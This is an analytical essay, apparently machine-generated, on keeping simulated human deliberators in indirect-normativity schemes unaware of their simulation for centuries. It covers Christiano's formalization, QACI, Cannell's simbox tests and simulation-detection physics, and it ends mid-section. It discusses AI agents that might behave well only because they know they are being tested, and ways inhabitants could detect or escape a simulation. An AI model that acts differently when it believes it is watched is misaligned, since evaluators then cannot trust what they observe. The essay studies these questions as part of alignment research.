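# Keeping simulated deliberators unaware of their simulation for centuries

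## What would be simulated, and what would be hidden

Indirect normativity is a way of giving an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a goal without writing the goal down. Designers name a process that would work out the right goal and build the AI to pursue whatever that process would arrive at. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the usual example, which is finding out what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

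In several versions of the process, a program would simulate one or more human minds and let them reflect for a very long time, and the AI would adopt their conclusions. These simulated people are the deliberators. The operators are whoever runs the simulation and reads its result, whether people or an AI system. In a concealed simulation, the operators do not tell the deliberators that they are in a simulation. The deliberators live in a seemingly ordinary world, with neighbours, jobs and a recorded past, and they work out what they value without knowing that anyone outside is waiting for the answer.

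### Defining a goal by what people would conclude

The reason for simulating people is that nobody can write human values down. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* explains that a person's preferences could probably take the form of a function U that assigns a number to every possible world, but U is unlikely to have a short description, and the person does not know it anyway. So the person defines U(w), the value of a world w, as how good they would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. Somebody still has to specify that process.

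The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early attempt in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), though he declared the essay obsolete in its own text. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B, because he would ask for B if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, and it would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as an initial dynamic, a starting procedure for finding out what humanity would want an AI to do, and the answer could replace the procedure itself.

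Eight years later Paul Christiano tried to pin down such a process precisely enough that one could, in principle, write it as code. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, did not think that he had an adequate solution to controlling an AI. He claimed something weaker: that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. His companion post, *formalizing value extrapolation*, drew a long discussion, and between them the steps come out like this:

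1. Take a particular human and record brain-imaging data. Define H as the mathematical model of that brain which a brute-force search would find to explain the data.
2. Define T, an idealized computer without limits. An exact description of a Turing machine would do, or of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory.
3. Let H use T. The person can build a pleasant place to work, and can create company out of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.
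4. When the person, or whatever community has grown up around them, has finished deliberating, the process outputs a single number.
5. Give the AI in the real world the goal of making that number high.

The last step makes sense even though the AI cannot intervene in the calculation, because the deliberators have unlimited computing power. They can simulate the AI, watch how it reasons and what it does, and choose a high or low number accordingly.

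The AI only has to reason about what this process would probably output, without running it, much as one can be confident that H would disapprove of torture without simulating H for a century. Critics in the discussion worried that a weak early AI might be unable to draw such inferences from raw brain-imaging data, and that a strong one might decide it had to run the whole process and use up the universe's resources on the computation. One participant found the indirect approach absurd because living researchers could do the thinking themselves. Christiano favors it because, with a catastrophe threatening, he would rather leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

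The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, puts its deliberator in much more familiar surroundings. *The qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists it as an implementation of long reflection and of coherent extrapolated volition. Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, wrote out the mathematics. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a large block of random data, called the question. A user works with it for a fixed interval, say a day, and then saves a file, called the answer. The AI's goal depends on what that file would have contained if the random data had been a readable request, such as "return a good scoring of actions", so the content of the real answer hardly matters.

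Leake and Persson make that exact by defining a search over possible universes and pairs of programs. In each pair, one program finds the block of data in a state of the world, and the other replaces it with a different block of the same length. The search favours simple, fast programs, and altered worlds that share more of their past with the original. It then looks for the answer in the altered world's future and reads it as a formula, which yields a function that scores every action open to the AI between 0 and 1. An answer may also call for another interval, with a new question that includes notes from the last one. With one-day intervals, 500 years of thought would be a chain of about 183,000 days. The user would wake each day with the memories of the same first morning and learn of the earlier days only through the notes.

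### What the deliberators know

Christiano told a critic that deliberators in his design, on finding themselves with apparently infinitely powerful computers, would realize almost at once that their situation is hypothetical. No ordinary world contains such computers, but the design requires them. The deliberators must also know about the AI outside, because they have to examine it to choose the number.

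In QACI, the user has to know the scheme in advance for it to work. A user who expects a gigabyte of noise and instead finds an English sentence followed by padding can therefore be practically certain of being in the counterfactual. The formula in the answer even receives, as one of its inputs, the hypothesis about which universe the user inhabits. Nobody tells the user's neighbours anything, so if the AI simulates the day in full detail, they live through it without being told it is simulated, though the simulation has to stay believable for only that day.

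Coherent extrapolated volition is harder to classify, because the AI might only predict people and never simulate them. Yudkowsky introduces the method as "something complicated" and allows the AI to work from a complete readout of Fred's brain or from an approximate model of his mind. In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his first condition is that people know everything the AI knows, so they would also know about the extrapolation.

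Concealment is therefore a variant of these proposals and was not part of any original design. No one seems to have circulated a full design for hiding a simulation from its deliberators for centuries. QACI comes closest to explicitly rejecting concealment, since it requires that the user understand the plan.

A designer who wants concealment has to change the deliberators' task as well as their surroundings. Deliberators who have never heard of the AI cannot grade it, and they have no reason to write a formula for it to follow. The operators would have to infer the result from what the deliberators write, teach and vote for, which would return a good deal of judgment to the operators. To avoid this, the operators could include an AI project in the cover story, the account of the world and its past that they want the deliberators to believe. The deliberators would then have their own reasons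 to state a goal in exact terms.

Concealment also conflicts more deeply with the idea of extrapolation. Extrapolation should remove mistakes like Fred's about the boxes, but a deliberator unaware of the simulation keeps for life a mistake that the operators planted. A defender can reply that this mistake has no bearing on most moral questions, just as Fred's ignorance of astronomy has no bearing on which box he wants. That seems right for questions about friendship or punishment, but it is much less clear for the question of what people owe to simulated beings, which could matter a great deal to an AI able to create them. Christiano remarked that if he discovered he was in a clearly hypothetical situation, his views on the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals would change. This could equally support concealment, because knowing about the simulation distorts the answer, or count against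 it, because the changed answer may be better informed.

### Why hide it, and why for so long

The plainest reason for concealment is that knowing about the simulation could affect the deliberator's state of mind. After Christiano gave an informal example involving a hundred years of thought, a critic imagined being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of your life on one moral question. You might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite, and the critic said a simulated copy of you would feel exactly the same. Christiano replied that his deliberator could create an extremely pleasant environment and a community to share it. That addresses boredom and loneliness, but it does less about the strain of knowing that a whole world is waiting for your conclusion, or the temptation to shape the conclusion for that audience. Concealment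 would remove this temptation because the deliberators wouldn't know they had an audience.

Some of the other objections to Christiano's setting are reasons to simulate an ordinary world, but not to hide the simulation from its inhabitants. Critics pointed out that a person with unlimited computing power could fall into wireheading, the direct stimulation of one's own pleasure, or could put the question off indefinitely. That person would also have to build a productive society from nothing while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. A simulated town with schools and shops avoids much of this, even if its inhabitants know it is a simulation. An assessment of the concealed variant should therefore distinguish the supposed benefits of secrecy from those of ordinary surroundings.

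The spans are long because moral change is slow. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to run far enough that people would look back with horror on some practice that seems normal today, and he noted that racially segregated buses were still within living memory. If the operators stop early, they get whatever the deliberators happen to believe that year. Waiting increases what Yudkowsky calls distance, the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the present-day person it started from. At long distance, that person finds the wish incomprehensible. Operators who receive a conclusion after 500 years of debate may be unable to tell whether it is an insight or the doctrine of a society that went wrong.

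A simulated world that has to seem ordinary would also go through many generations over a long run. Christiano's deliberator need never age, but ordinary people live for about eighty years, and 500 years is roughly twenty generations. So the final conclusions would come from people the operators never selected.

All these years are subjective time, meaning time as the inhabitants experience it. If the computer runs their world k times faster than ours, T years inside take T/k years outside, so at a thousandfold speed 500 subjective years take half a year. The inhabitants cannot feel the speed, or a pause, because their clocks and brains run and stop together with everything else in their world. But at that speed, 333 days pass inside while a human operator sleeps for eight hours. If an inhabitant notices an anomaly (an observation that does not fit the cover story or the world's apparent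 laws) and the operators take ten minutes to respond, the inhabitant has had a week to tell people about it. Human staff could not supervise such a world at full speed, so they would have to leave the supervision to software or slow the simulation down whenever something needed their attention.

### Ignorance, suspicion and discovery

Deliberators can be ignorant of the simulation, suspect it, or discover it, so asking only whether they "know" is too coarse. An ignorant deliberator gives no real weight to the idea that their world is a simulation, either because it never came up or because they considered it and set it aside. One who suspects it gives the idea real probability but has no decisive evidence. One who has discovered it firmly believes, based on evidence, that the world is a simulation and that someone hid this from its inhabitants.

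A student who reads a philosophical argument that people like us may well be simulated, and then puts the chance at one in five, has reached suspicion even though nothing in the world has gone wrong. Discovery requires being certain that the world is a simulation and also that someone runs it on purpose and meant to deceive the people in it. Someone who is sure of the simulation might still doubt that anyone intended it or the deception, and would then have no one to feel betrayed by. Suspicion and discovery are states of individuals, so in a population of millions a handful of people may have discovered the truth while thousands suspect it and the rest have never thought about it. The result depends most on the state of the people whose conclusions the operators will read, and on whom those people listen to.

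Anyone who designs such a process or judges its result has to ask whether the inhabitants can stay unaware for centuries, given everything they can observe, infer and tell one another. They also have to ask how discovery would affect the deliberators' trust, their willingness to cooperate and the worth of what they report. If discovery does little harm, fragile concealment may be good enough. If it ruins the result, concealment that holds for 400 of its 500 years could be worth no more than concealment that fails in the first decade, unless the operators can salvage what the deliberators had concluded before they found out.

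## Choosing a world that can stay ordinary for centuries

A concealed simulation that runs for centuries cannot be ordinary in every respect. If the inhabitants have ordinary lifespans, nobody who begins the reflection will live to finish it. If one person does see it through, the cover story has to explain how they lived so long. If society keeps changing, it may eventually build simulations of its own.

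### Four ways to fill five centuries

The smallest of four possible worlds is a closed settlement, such as an island village, where children take over from their parents. Either all the adults or an elected council could deliberate, and they would pass on their thinking through teaching, argument and books. But each generation would interpret its ancestors' ideas differently, so by year 400 the founders' words might survive with a different meaning.

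The cover story has to explain why there are so few people, why nobody leaves and why hardly anyone visits. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), Jacob Cannell wanted to raise AI systems that believe they are human, and mentioned a sleeper-ship colony as a natural reason for a small population. Distance explains the colony's isolation, but people whose ancestors built a starship know about computers. An island with sailing ships avoids that problem but needs another reason to stay isolated. The deliberators' conclusion could reach the operators through a document that the settlement maintains for its own purposes, such as a charter that every generation debates and revises.

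A whole civilization would make for better debate because it would have strangers, rival traditions, minorities with reasons to object, and specialists who catch one another's mistakes. Ideas would pass down through schools, temples, laws and libraries, as they do now, and the operators would not need to explain why the world ends at the harbour. But there would be geologists and astronomers on every continent, and their results would all have to agree. There would also be no single conclusion to collect after 500 years. The operators would have to choose between the majority view, the law, the most respected philosophers and the long-run trend, and that choice could matter as much as anything the inhabitants thought.

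Another design has the same few deliberators live through a short term, say ten years, after which the operators reset them and their world to the starting point and keep only an archive of what they wrote. Fifty terms make 500 years. QACI does something similar with one-day intervals, though its user knows the scheme. In a concealed version, the archive has to pass for other people's work, perhaps that of a school of dead scholars, and a deliberator may notice that these scholars share all of the deliberator's own favourite examples and turns of phrase. If each term adds 1,000 pages, the fiftieth begins with 49,000, which take 980 days to read at fifty pages a day, more than a quarter of the term. But the world only has to stay ordinary for ten years at a time, and the operators can easily collect the conclusion because the archive is already written for a reader who remembers nothing. It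 is less certain how much of the reflection survives so many memory resets.

The last option is a world where people live for a thousand years. Someone who raises a question could settle it four centuries later and still remember why they rejected the alternatives. The operators would read the answer in that person's books. People born in such a world would find long lives ordinary. Copies of real people, who remember their grandparents dying, would have to be told that aging had been cured, or have their memories edited.

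Long lives would change the values under study. A steady population of 1,000 people who each live 1,000 years has one birth a year, compared with twelve or thirteen if they live to eighty. Children would be rare and most deaths would be accidents, so their conclusions about risk, punishment or inheritance might not apply to us. Nobody has lived much past 120, so we also don't know what a human mind is like after three centuries.

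The settlement looks easiest to keep convincing for one continuous run of 500 years. But the civilization's conclusions would have a better claim to adoption, because more kinds of people would have had a chance to object to them.

### Holding technology back

If a world starts with European knowledge of about 1600 and keeps to the pace of real history, its people will have telescopes within ten years and microscopes soon after. They will have electronic computers by about year 345 and, by about year 425, AI systems that can hold a conversation and write software. The remaining 75 years would take them past the present day. Starting at the level of 400 BCE would delay these inventions, but a community that the operators chose for its love of thinking may not keep to the pace of real history.

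If the operators want to prevent this, the inhabitants' thinkers have to accept the reason. The safest reason is one that is true in their world, because it will hold up however often the inhabitants check it. For example, an island without metal ore or coal cannot support a chip industry, and neither can 1,000 people who also have to grow their own food.

Scarcity does much less to stop instruments and ideas. In the 1670s the Dutch draper Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a tiny lens he had made himself, and any village with glass could do the same. The idea of a computer needs even less equipment. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built one. John Conway explored his Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules, with counters on a Go board. A community with centuries to spend on logic is more likely than most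 to have such ideas.

A religious or moral ban could reach further, but the thinkers would ask what justifies it. Any answer that satisfied them would be a doctrine about knowledge, nature or obedience, and it would influence everything else they concluded, so the operators would be reading conclusions shaped by a doctrine they had planted. The ban would also have to last. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing in each generation, independently of the others, its chance of surviving twenty generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even at 1% per generation, it would collapse within twenty generations in nearly one run in five.

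The operators could also alter the world's history and science so that its inhabitants expect AI much later, as Cannell suggested. Brains would look more powerful than ours, computers would be weaker and AI would be harder. He saw a drawback, since he wanted the inhabitants to help invent better computers. In later discussions he described worlds with a dualistic physics, where minds are separate from matter and matter doesn't support computing. Such a physics could rule out fast machines, but it is hard to see how it could rule out computation entirely, because people who can follow written rules can carry out any program by hand, given enough time and paper.

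Letting technology advance would give the deliberators an AI project of their own, and so a reason to state the AI's goal exactly. But each new instrument would let them test their world more closely and increase the computation needed to run it, and once they could simulate people, they would have a new reason to wonder whether they were simulated themselves. The design with ten-year terms avoids part of this dilemma. Its deliberators could start with computers and a good understanding of AI, and their technology would never advance more than ten years beyond that. But they would also know from the start what a simulation is.

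### Cannell's simbox

A more radical approach withholds the concepts along with the machines. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposed testing designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, in simulation sandboxes, or simboxes. Agents would grow up in a simulated society and have to cooperate and compete to survive. Human judges would score how far each agent helped the others. In the most ambitious test, one agent would gain decisive power and have to choose whether to save its world or destroy it, without learning that the world is a simulation. The secrecy matters because an agent that knows about the test may behave well only to pass it.

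Cannell would keep the secret mainly by controlling what agents can learn. They are born and die inside the simulation, and for many of them only a score leaves it. They live in low-tech worlds and have no words for computation or simulation. Their senses develop to fit their own world's physics, so an agent raised in a cartoon world would have no reason to find our world more real. Magic replaces technology, giving agents a hard puzzle worth solving, and it can supply counterparts to nuclear weapons or to uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. He argued that even a von Neumann or an Einstein, if raised in a village around 400 BCE, might at best become a Plato and would more likely become a farmer.

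Cannell dismissed the idea of inhabitants waking up and hacking their way out as "just bad sci-fi". Religion worried him more. An agent that expects a god to judge its life has a selfish reason to act kindly, so its evaluators can no longer tell whether it is altruistic. He therefore wanted worlds without such beliefs, or with gods who judge people by rules that have little to do with kindness. The same worry applies to deliberators, because concealment is supposed to free them from thinking about an audience, and they would think of a divine judge as one. Cannell observed that human societies have repeatedly come to believe in an afterlife and divine judgment, though he took some hope from Confucianism and the Greek philosophers. The operators of a twenty-generation run should probably expect such a religion to appear.

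McCluskey (2022), in *Blog post review*, thought simboxes were promising but would fail by default, mostly because of the cost of computing. He doubted that they could simulate enough people. He argued that a village may be enough to expose a psychopath, but that it takes a larger society to show how an agent treats outsiders. He also worried that an agent in a world with few resources would be less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world instead seems to offer astronomical resources, the agent may try to build a planet-sized computer. The attempt will presumably fail, and the agent might then realize it is in a simulation, unless the simulation shuts down first.

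These objections also apply to deliberators. Villagers who rarely meet a stranger have little basis for judging what people owe to strangers, and a community that has only ever shared one island may have little to say about how to use a galaxy. McCluskey also asked how much fiction security-minded people would have to write for these worlds if they had to keep out nearly all human literature. The missing books would also be a serious loss for a community that is supposed to reason well about ethics.

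A commenter on Cannell's earlier post raised a more basic objection. The commenter argued that a world with no visible creator must grow from a very simple beginning, because anything more complicated points to a designer. Running such a world until it produces a civilization would take far too much computation, and any shortcuts would leave traces. Cannell replied that physics already provides the simple beginning, and that the operators could start the simulation only a few generations before the period they care about. Starting late solves the computation problem but not the problem of traces, since the operators would still have to invent everything older than the starting date.

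Cannell also compared his plan with the short story *That Alien Message*, in which a civilization's scientists work out the physics of another world from very little data. He thought the story depended on the outsiders making themselves known. In his own worlds, information would flow in only during construction, and after that it would only flow out. That condition is very demanding, and he breaks it in the same post by letting the operators send dreams, rearrange small things and take control of minor characters.

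The length of the simulation is a further difficulty. Cannell did not plan to run early simboxes for many generations or to let them reach a scientific revolution. His village genius has only one lifetime, but over 500 years later geniuses would read the work of earlier ones and could build on it.

### Deliberating without the concepts

People can suspect that their world is unreal even without computers. Cannell noted that Plato came vaguely close to the idea of a simulated world, and that some Gnostics, members of ancient religious movements, believed in an early equivalent. The suspicion is harder to make precise or test without the concept of computation.

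Much of what an AI should aim for concerns matters that a low-tech society understands, such as cruelty, fairness, promises and what makes a life go well. People still read Aristotle and Confucius on these subjects. Villagers could even think about the AI in other terms, by asking what to request from a spirit that grants every wish literally, or how to restrain a ruler nobody can depose. The operators could introduce these questions through a legend.

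The difficulty comes with questions about things the villagers cannot imagine, such as whether it would be good to create a trillion happy minds, whether a copy of a person has to keep that person's promises, and whether anyone may pause a mind for a century. Magic could supply stand-ins, perhaps a spirit that splits in two or a sorcerer who dreams people into existence. But a philosopher who thinks hard about what the sorcerer owes to the people in the dream will soon wonder whether they are being dreamed too. The closer a stand-in is to the real question, the more it reveals about the simulation, and I doubt any choice of vocabulary can prevent this.

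Villagers who have never heard of computation would also write principles rather than formulas. If they concluded that no one should be another person's master, someone outside the simulation would have to decide whether that covers copies, simulated people and the AI itself, and could end up deciding more than the villagers did.

One remedy is to end the concealment before the work is finished. Cannell's earlier post allowed for eventually "dissolving the veil". His simbox proposal has a related step in which the operators, when a test ends, can take the other agents out, living or dead, and ask which of several worlds they would like to return to. Operators could likewise tell the last generation the truth and ask whether the translation is faithful. The result would then depend on how people respond to learning that they have been deceived all their lives.

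### A settlement of 1,000 people over 500 years

One example is an island about fifteen kilometres long, with good soil, timber, clay and sand but no metal ore or coal. In year 0 the operators place 1,000 founders of all ages there, with roughly the knowledge of 1600, a printing press and a small library. The founders remember a crowded mainland, a quarrel with its rulers and a voyage into exile. The operators invented those memories, but everyone born later remembers only what happened on the island.

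The exiles have a charter that sets out how people should live. It also contains a standing question: what should we ask of a ruler who could do anything? Every twenty-five years the adults debate the charter, revise it and vote, and the operators will take the last revision as the settlement's conclusion. Once a year a ship from the mainland brings metal, cloth and letters, and stays at anchor for two weeks. The terms of the exile forbid it to carry passengers, weapons or scientific instruments. The operators' software plays the crew and writes the letters, and nobody simulates the mainland.

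To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the population stays level and everyone lives to eighty.

| What | Rate | Total over 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Life on the island | 1,000 people at any time | 500,000 person-years |
| Births | 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5 a year | 6,250, or 7,250 people including the founders |
| Generations | one every 25 years | 20 |
| Charter revisions | one per generation | 20 |
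| Assembly minutes | one set a week | about 26,000 sets |
| Weather log | one entry a day | about 182,600 entries |
| Ship visits | one a year | 500 |
| Visiting sailors | crew of 30, each serving 20 years | about 750 people |
| Letters from the mainland | 100 per visit | 50,000 |

The invented memories fade fairly quickly. A founder who was twenty in year 0 dies in year 60, and a child of ten who heard that founder's stories dies in year 130. For the remaining 370 years, nobody on the island has met an adult founder. Historians would have only documents about the voyage, but many generations to compare them.

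The islanders also become one extended family. Twenty generations back, each islander's family tree has 2²⁰ places, a little over a million, and at most 1,000 founders to fill them. This may make the society peaceful, but it also leaves the islanders with few independent traditions and little experience of people who are truly different.

In this cover story, the exile explains the small population, the lack of visitors and the shortage of instruments without requiring the islanders to believe that knowledge is wicked. An exile of fifty years is easy to believe, but any good historian will find it odd that every mainland ruler upholds one for 500 years. A ship that never changes will also seem odd. If the sailors bring news of progress, the islanders will want to know how the new machines work, and if they never do, the islanders will wonder what has gone wrong on the mainland.

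Someone will also build a boat. The islanders have timber and know how to sail, and over twenty generations some will want to see the mainland. The operators can send a storm, simulate a coast for them to land on, or stop running the people who leave, which may amount to killing them. It is believable that a few boats would never come back, but if none ever does, the islanders will start to ask why.

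If the simulation runs a thousand times faster than the outside world, the ship arrives every 8.8 hours and stays for about twenty minutes, both in outside time. Human operators could approve the year's news between visits but could not follow the conversations on the dock. Everyone who voted on the last charter the operators receive was born after year 420.

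## Generating a world without contradictions

The operators of the island settlement would produce its world in two ways. They would use full-state simulation for the island, with a program running it from moment to moment whether or not anyone is looking. The mainland exists only in letters and sailors' talk, so they would use on-demand detail, with software generating facts about it as the conversation requires. Most long simulations would probably combine the two methods, and the choice of which parts to simulate in full affects both how much computation the world needs and how it can go wrong.

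### One stored state

A full-state simulation stores everything about the world at one moment as a state s, then applies a fixed rule f to get the next state, f(s). Conway's Game of Life works this way. Everything the inhabitants observe is read from that one state, so two islanders who look at the same boulder see the same boulder. If one of them carves a name into it, the carving, the memory of it and the diary entry about it all come from the same sequence of states, so nobody has to check that they agree.

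This protection starts in year 0 and extends only to the shoreline. The operators have to compose the starting state, including its full-grown trees, worn tools and forty-year-old founders, and f produced none of it. Suppose the founders remember a ten-year drought at home, but their ship's timbers have wide growth rings for those years. The simulation will preserve that mismatch for as long as the timbers last. The operators also write every later ship, sailor and letter into the state from outside, and f can't ensure that this year's letters agree with last year's.

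The information and energy needed depend on how finely the program divides the world. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) derives lower limits from the maximum information a region of space can hold and the minimum energy needed to write one bit. Describing the Earth down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ cm, would take about 10⁷⁵ bits. Just recording them would use as much energy as converting all the stars of a globular cluster into energy would release. Vazza then estimated the coarsest Earth that would still fit human observations. Because detectors pick up high-energy neutrinos that have crossed the whole planet, he arrived at a resolution of about 10⁻²¹ cm, which requires about 10⁵¹ bits. Writing those bits takes only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes, but Vazza argues that not even a black hole used as a computer could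 run such a simulation fast enough.

The islanders have no neutrino detectors, so a far coarser grid would do. Suppose the operators simulate 100 square kilometres of land to ten metres above and below the surface, a volume of two billion cubic metres. Cells one millimetre wide would divide this into 2 × 10¹⁸ cells. If the computer updates each cell a thousand times per subjective second, with one operation per update, simulating 500 years takes about 3 × 10³¹ operations. Cells a micrometre wide, roughly the size of the bacteria Leeuwenhoek saw, raise the total to about 3 × 10⁴⁰. Both figures are underestimates, because realistic physics would need many operations per cell at each update.

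### Bostrom's case for on-demand detail

*Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001, published 2003) makes the standard case for simulating most detail only when it is needed. Bostrom argues that the simulation only has to keep people from noticing irregularities as they interact with it in normal human ways. The simulators can therefore leave out the inside of the Earth and store distant stars in highly compressed form, though objects in places where people live may need continuous simulation. They can fill in microscopic detail when someone is about to look through a microscope, which they will know because they keep track of what everyone believes. If an error does occur, he says, the simulators can edit the witnesses' brains or rerun the last few seconds.

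That leaves the brains, which need most of the computation. Bostrom gives two estimates for simulating a single brain. Scaling up from a well-understood piece of nerve tissue in the retina gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second, while counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. The senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second. On the island, 1,000 people over 500 years make 1.6 × 10¹³ person-seconds. Multiplying this by Bostrom's figures gives the first three totals below, and the other two are for the grids from the last section.

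| What the computer has to produce | Total over 500 years |
|---|---|
| Sensory input for 1,000 people | 1.6 × 10²¹ bits |
| Brains, low estimate | 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations |
| Brains, high estimate | 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations |
| Island in millimetre cells | 3 × 10³¹ operations |
| Island in micrometre cells | 3 × 10⁴⁰ operations |

Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. It could simulate the islanders' brains for all 500 years in 18 days on the low estimate, or in about fifty years on the high one. Even on the high estimate, the micrometre grid takes twenty billion times as much computation as the brains. No operator would run a full-state world fine enough for a microscope if generating detail on demand would work as well.

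In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) pointed out that 10⁸ bits a second covers only the input to the senses, and leaves out the computation needed to find the right bits. Those bits have to fool everyone consistently and respect the known laws of physics. They compared this reasoning to saying that chess is easy because a game has only three possible outcomes.

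The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder asked in Big Think what algorithm could recognize conscious beings, work out their intentions and quickly fill in the detail without ever causing an observable inconsistency. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) explains her objection with climate models. These models use cells tens of kilometres wide, but smaller processes inside a cell affect the weather far outside it, so modellers have to approximate them. They get the approximations about right only because they can check them against real weather. Operators could check an Earth-like island in the same way, but they would have nothing to check a world of magic against.

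Bostrom made an exception for devices that use unobserved microscopic events to produce results people can verify. His example is the computer, which a simulation may have to model down to its individual logic gates. The island has older examples in the yeast used for bread and beer and the germs that spread colds. A rule of thumb can simulate rising dough, but once the islanders have good lenses, the yeast they see has to match how fast the dough rose, and the order in which families fall ill has to match who visited whom. The operators then need a running record of where the yeast and germs are, which amounts to a small full-state simulation.

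*The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that superintelligent AI could invent details as needed and fix any inconsistencies. Bostrom compares this with procedural generation, which some video games use to create terrain as the player reaches it, and with dreams, which convince us even though they are full of absurdities. The comparison with dreams proves little here, because a dream has to convince one person for one night, whereas islanders can compare notes and keep them for centuries. His stronger point is that simulators have direct access to the inhabitants' brains and can see where their attention is about to turn. That answers the part of Hossenfelder's question about intentions, but it doesn't explain how the new details would agree with everything people have already seen.

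Bostrom also thinks that Vazza misses the point, since nobody needs to simulate a planet in full, and even Vazza's low-resolution Earth has the same detail everywhere. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. In their post about it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they complain that he never addresses Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza's figures are still useful to a designer because they imply that, if deliberators will have modern physics laboratories, the operators can't keep the world consistent by storing everything.

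### Do small flaws build up?

In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, the cosmologist John Barrow expects even careful simulators to eventually leave evidence that their world is simulated. They might take shortcuts, as Disney does when it animates light on a lake using rules of thumb instead of quantum electrodynamics. The result looks right unless someone looks too closely. Simulators who avoided such shortcuts would still have gaps and errors in their knowledge of nature's laws. Barrow thinks these flaws would build up over a long run until the simulation stopped working, unless its creators patched each problem as it arose. Scientists inside might then find the constants of nature slowly drifting. He also expects simulators to use error-correcting codes, and says each correction could look from inside like a sudden break in natural law.

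The operators' imperfect knowledge is less likely to cause contradictions in a full-state world than it seems. If their rule makes lead a little lighter than it is on Earth, lead has always been lighter there, and the islanders have no other lead to compare it with. The mistake creates a contradiction only if the islanders also have information from our world, such as a founder's memory of handling lead or a library book that lists the weights of metals. Such mistakes matter more to operators who want a world exactly like ours than to those who only want a consistent one.

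A full-state world can still drift. If rounding errors increased the island's heat by one millionth every day, it would have 20% more heat after 500 years (182,600 days). If temperature measured from absolute zero rose in proportion, 15 °C would become 73 °C. An error a thousand times smaller would add only about a twentieth of a degree. Programmers can prevent this kind of drift by choosing rules that conserve such quantities exactly. They have less protection against inventive inhabitants, who over 500 years may bring about a situation that nobody wrote a sensible rule for. This is the closest a full-state world comes to Barrow's simulation that stops working.

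His point about patches holds for any kind of world. If the operators replace the rule f with a better one in year 200, the stored state stays consistent, but nature behaves differently from that day on, and the islanders' older records still describe the old behaviour. Phasing the change in over fifty years turns a sudden break into a gradual drift, which is harder to notice but lasts longer.

The argument about error correction applies much less widely. A computer with error-correcting memory normally restores a flipped bit before the program uses it, so the inhabitants see neither the error nor the correction. They can see a sudden change only if the error affects their world before the computer corrects it. Barrow compares error correction to the machinery that repairs DNA, which usually works without the organism noticing.

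His argument is strongest when applied to shortcuts. An on-demand world uses separate rules of thumb for the lake, the weather and the yeast, and no shared state keeps them consistent. The contradictions are there from the start, and to find one, someone only has to compare two things that nobody has compared before.

### What instruments could reveal

Physicists have proposed several ways to look for signs that our own world is simulated. Vazza describes one by Beane and colleagues, who found that if a universe were computed on a cubic grid, the highest-energy cosmic rays would favour some directions over others. Bostrom replies that capable simulators would have little reason to use such a crude grid, and that physicists already have improved methods that remove the effect. The millimetre grid for the island is cruder still. On a simple grid, waves travel at slightly different speeds along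 the rows and along the diagonals, so an islander who timed ripples on a still pond might find evidence of the grid.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard begin with a fault familiar from video games, in which two objects that should collide pass through each other. Radiation could also flip bits in the computer's memory. If some parts of the machine had more errors than others, the inhabitants might even learn something about the hardware from the pattern. A simulation on a quantum computer has another weakness, because measuring a quantum system disturbs it. If the simulators spied on random parts of it, two simulated cryptographers might find noise on their line that they couldn't attribute to their equipment or an eavesdropper.

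Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard conclude that the operators of a concealed simulation could follow people's thoughts without detectable disturbance by reading only large-scale information in the brain. If the simulation ran on an ordinary computer, the operators could copy anything without leaving a trace. So they can safely read the deliberators' conclusions, but they risk detection when they change something in the world.

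*On testing the simulation theory* (Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues, 2017) proposes tests for on-demand detail, in which a simulation saves work by computing a result only when it becomes available to an observer. The tests build on the double-slit experiment, in which particles pass through two slits and land on a screen. The landings form bright and dark bands, as waves would, unless something records which slit each particle took. An experimenter would save the slit records on one USB drive and the screen data on another, repeat this many times, and then destroy half of the slit drives at random before looking at any data. If the simulation computes results on demand, the bands should appear only in screen data whose slit records were destroyed. Standard quantum mechanics predicts no such difference, because the particles landed long before anyone destroyed a drive.

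These proposals have produced no results, and the islanders would need several centuries of physics to try them, but the strategy behind them needs no equipment. Campbell and colleagues observe that a simulation has to stay consistent and avoid detection, and that an experimenter can try to make these requirements conflict. An islander does something similar by sending the same question to two cousins on the mainland and comparing their replies when the ship comes back.

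### Making separate details agree

Suppose the software writes each letter from the mainland without checking it against the others. A set of n letters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if each pair has a probability p of conflict, the expected number of contradictions is p × n(n − 1)/2.

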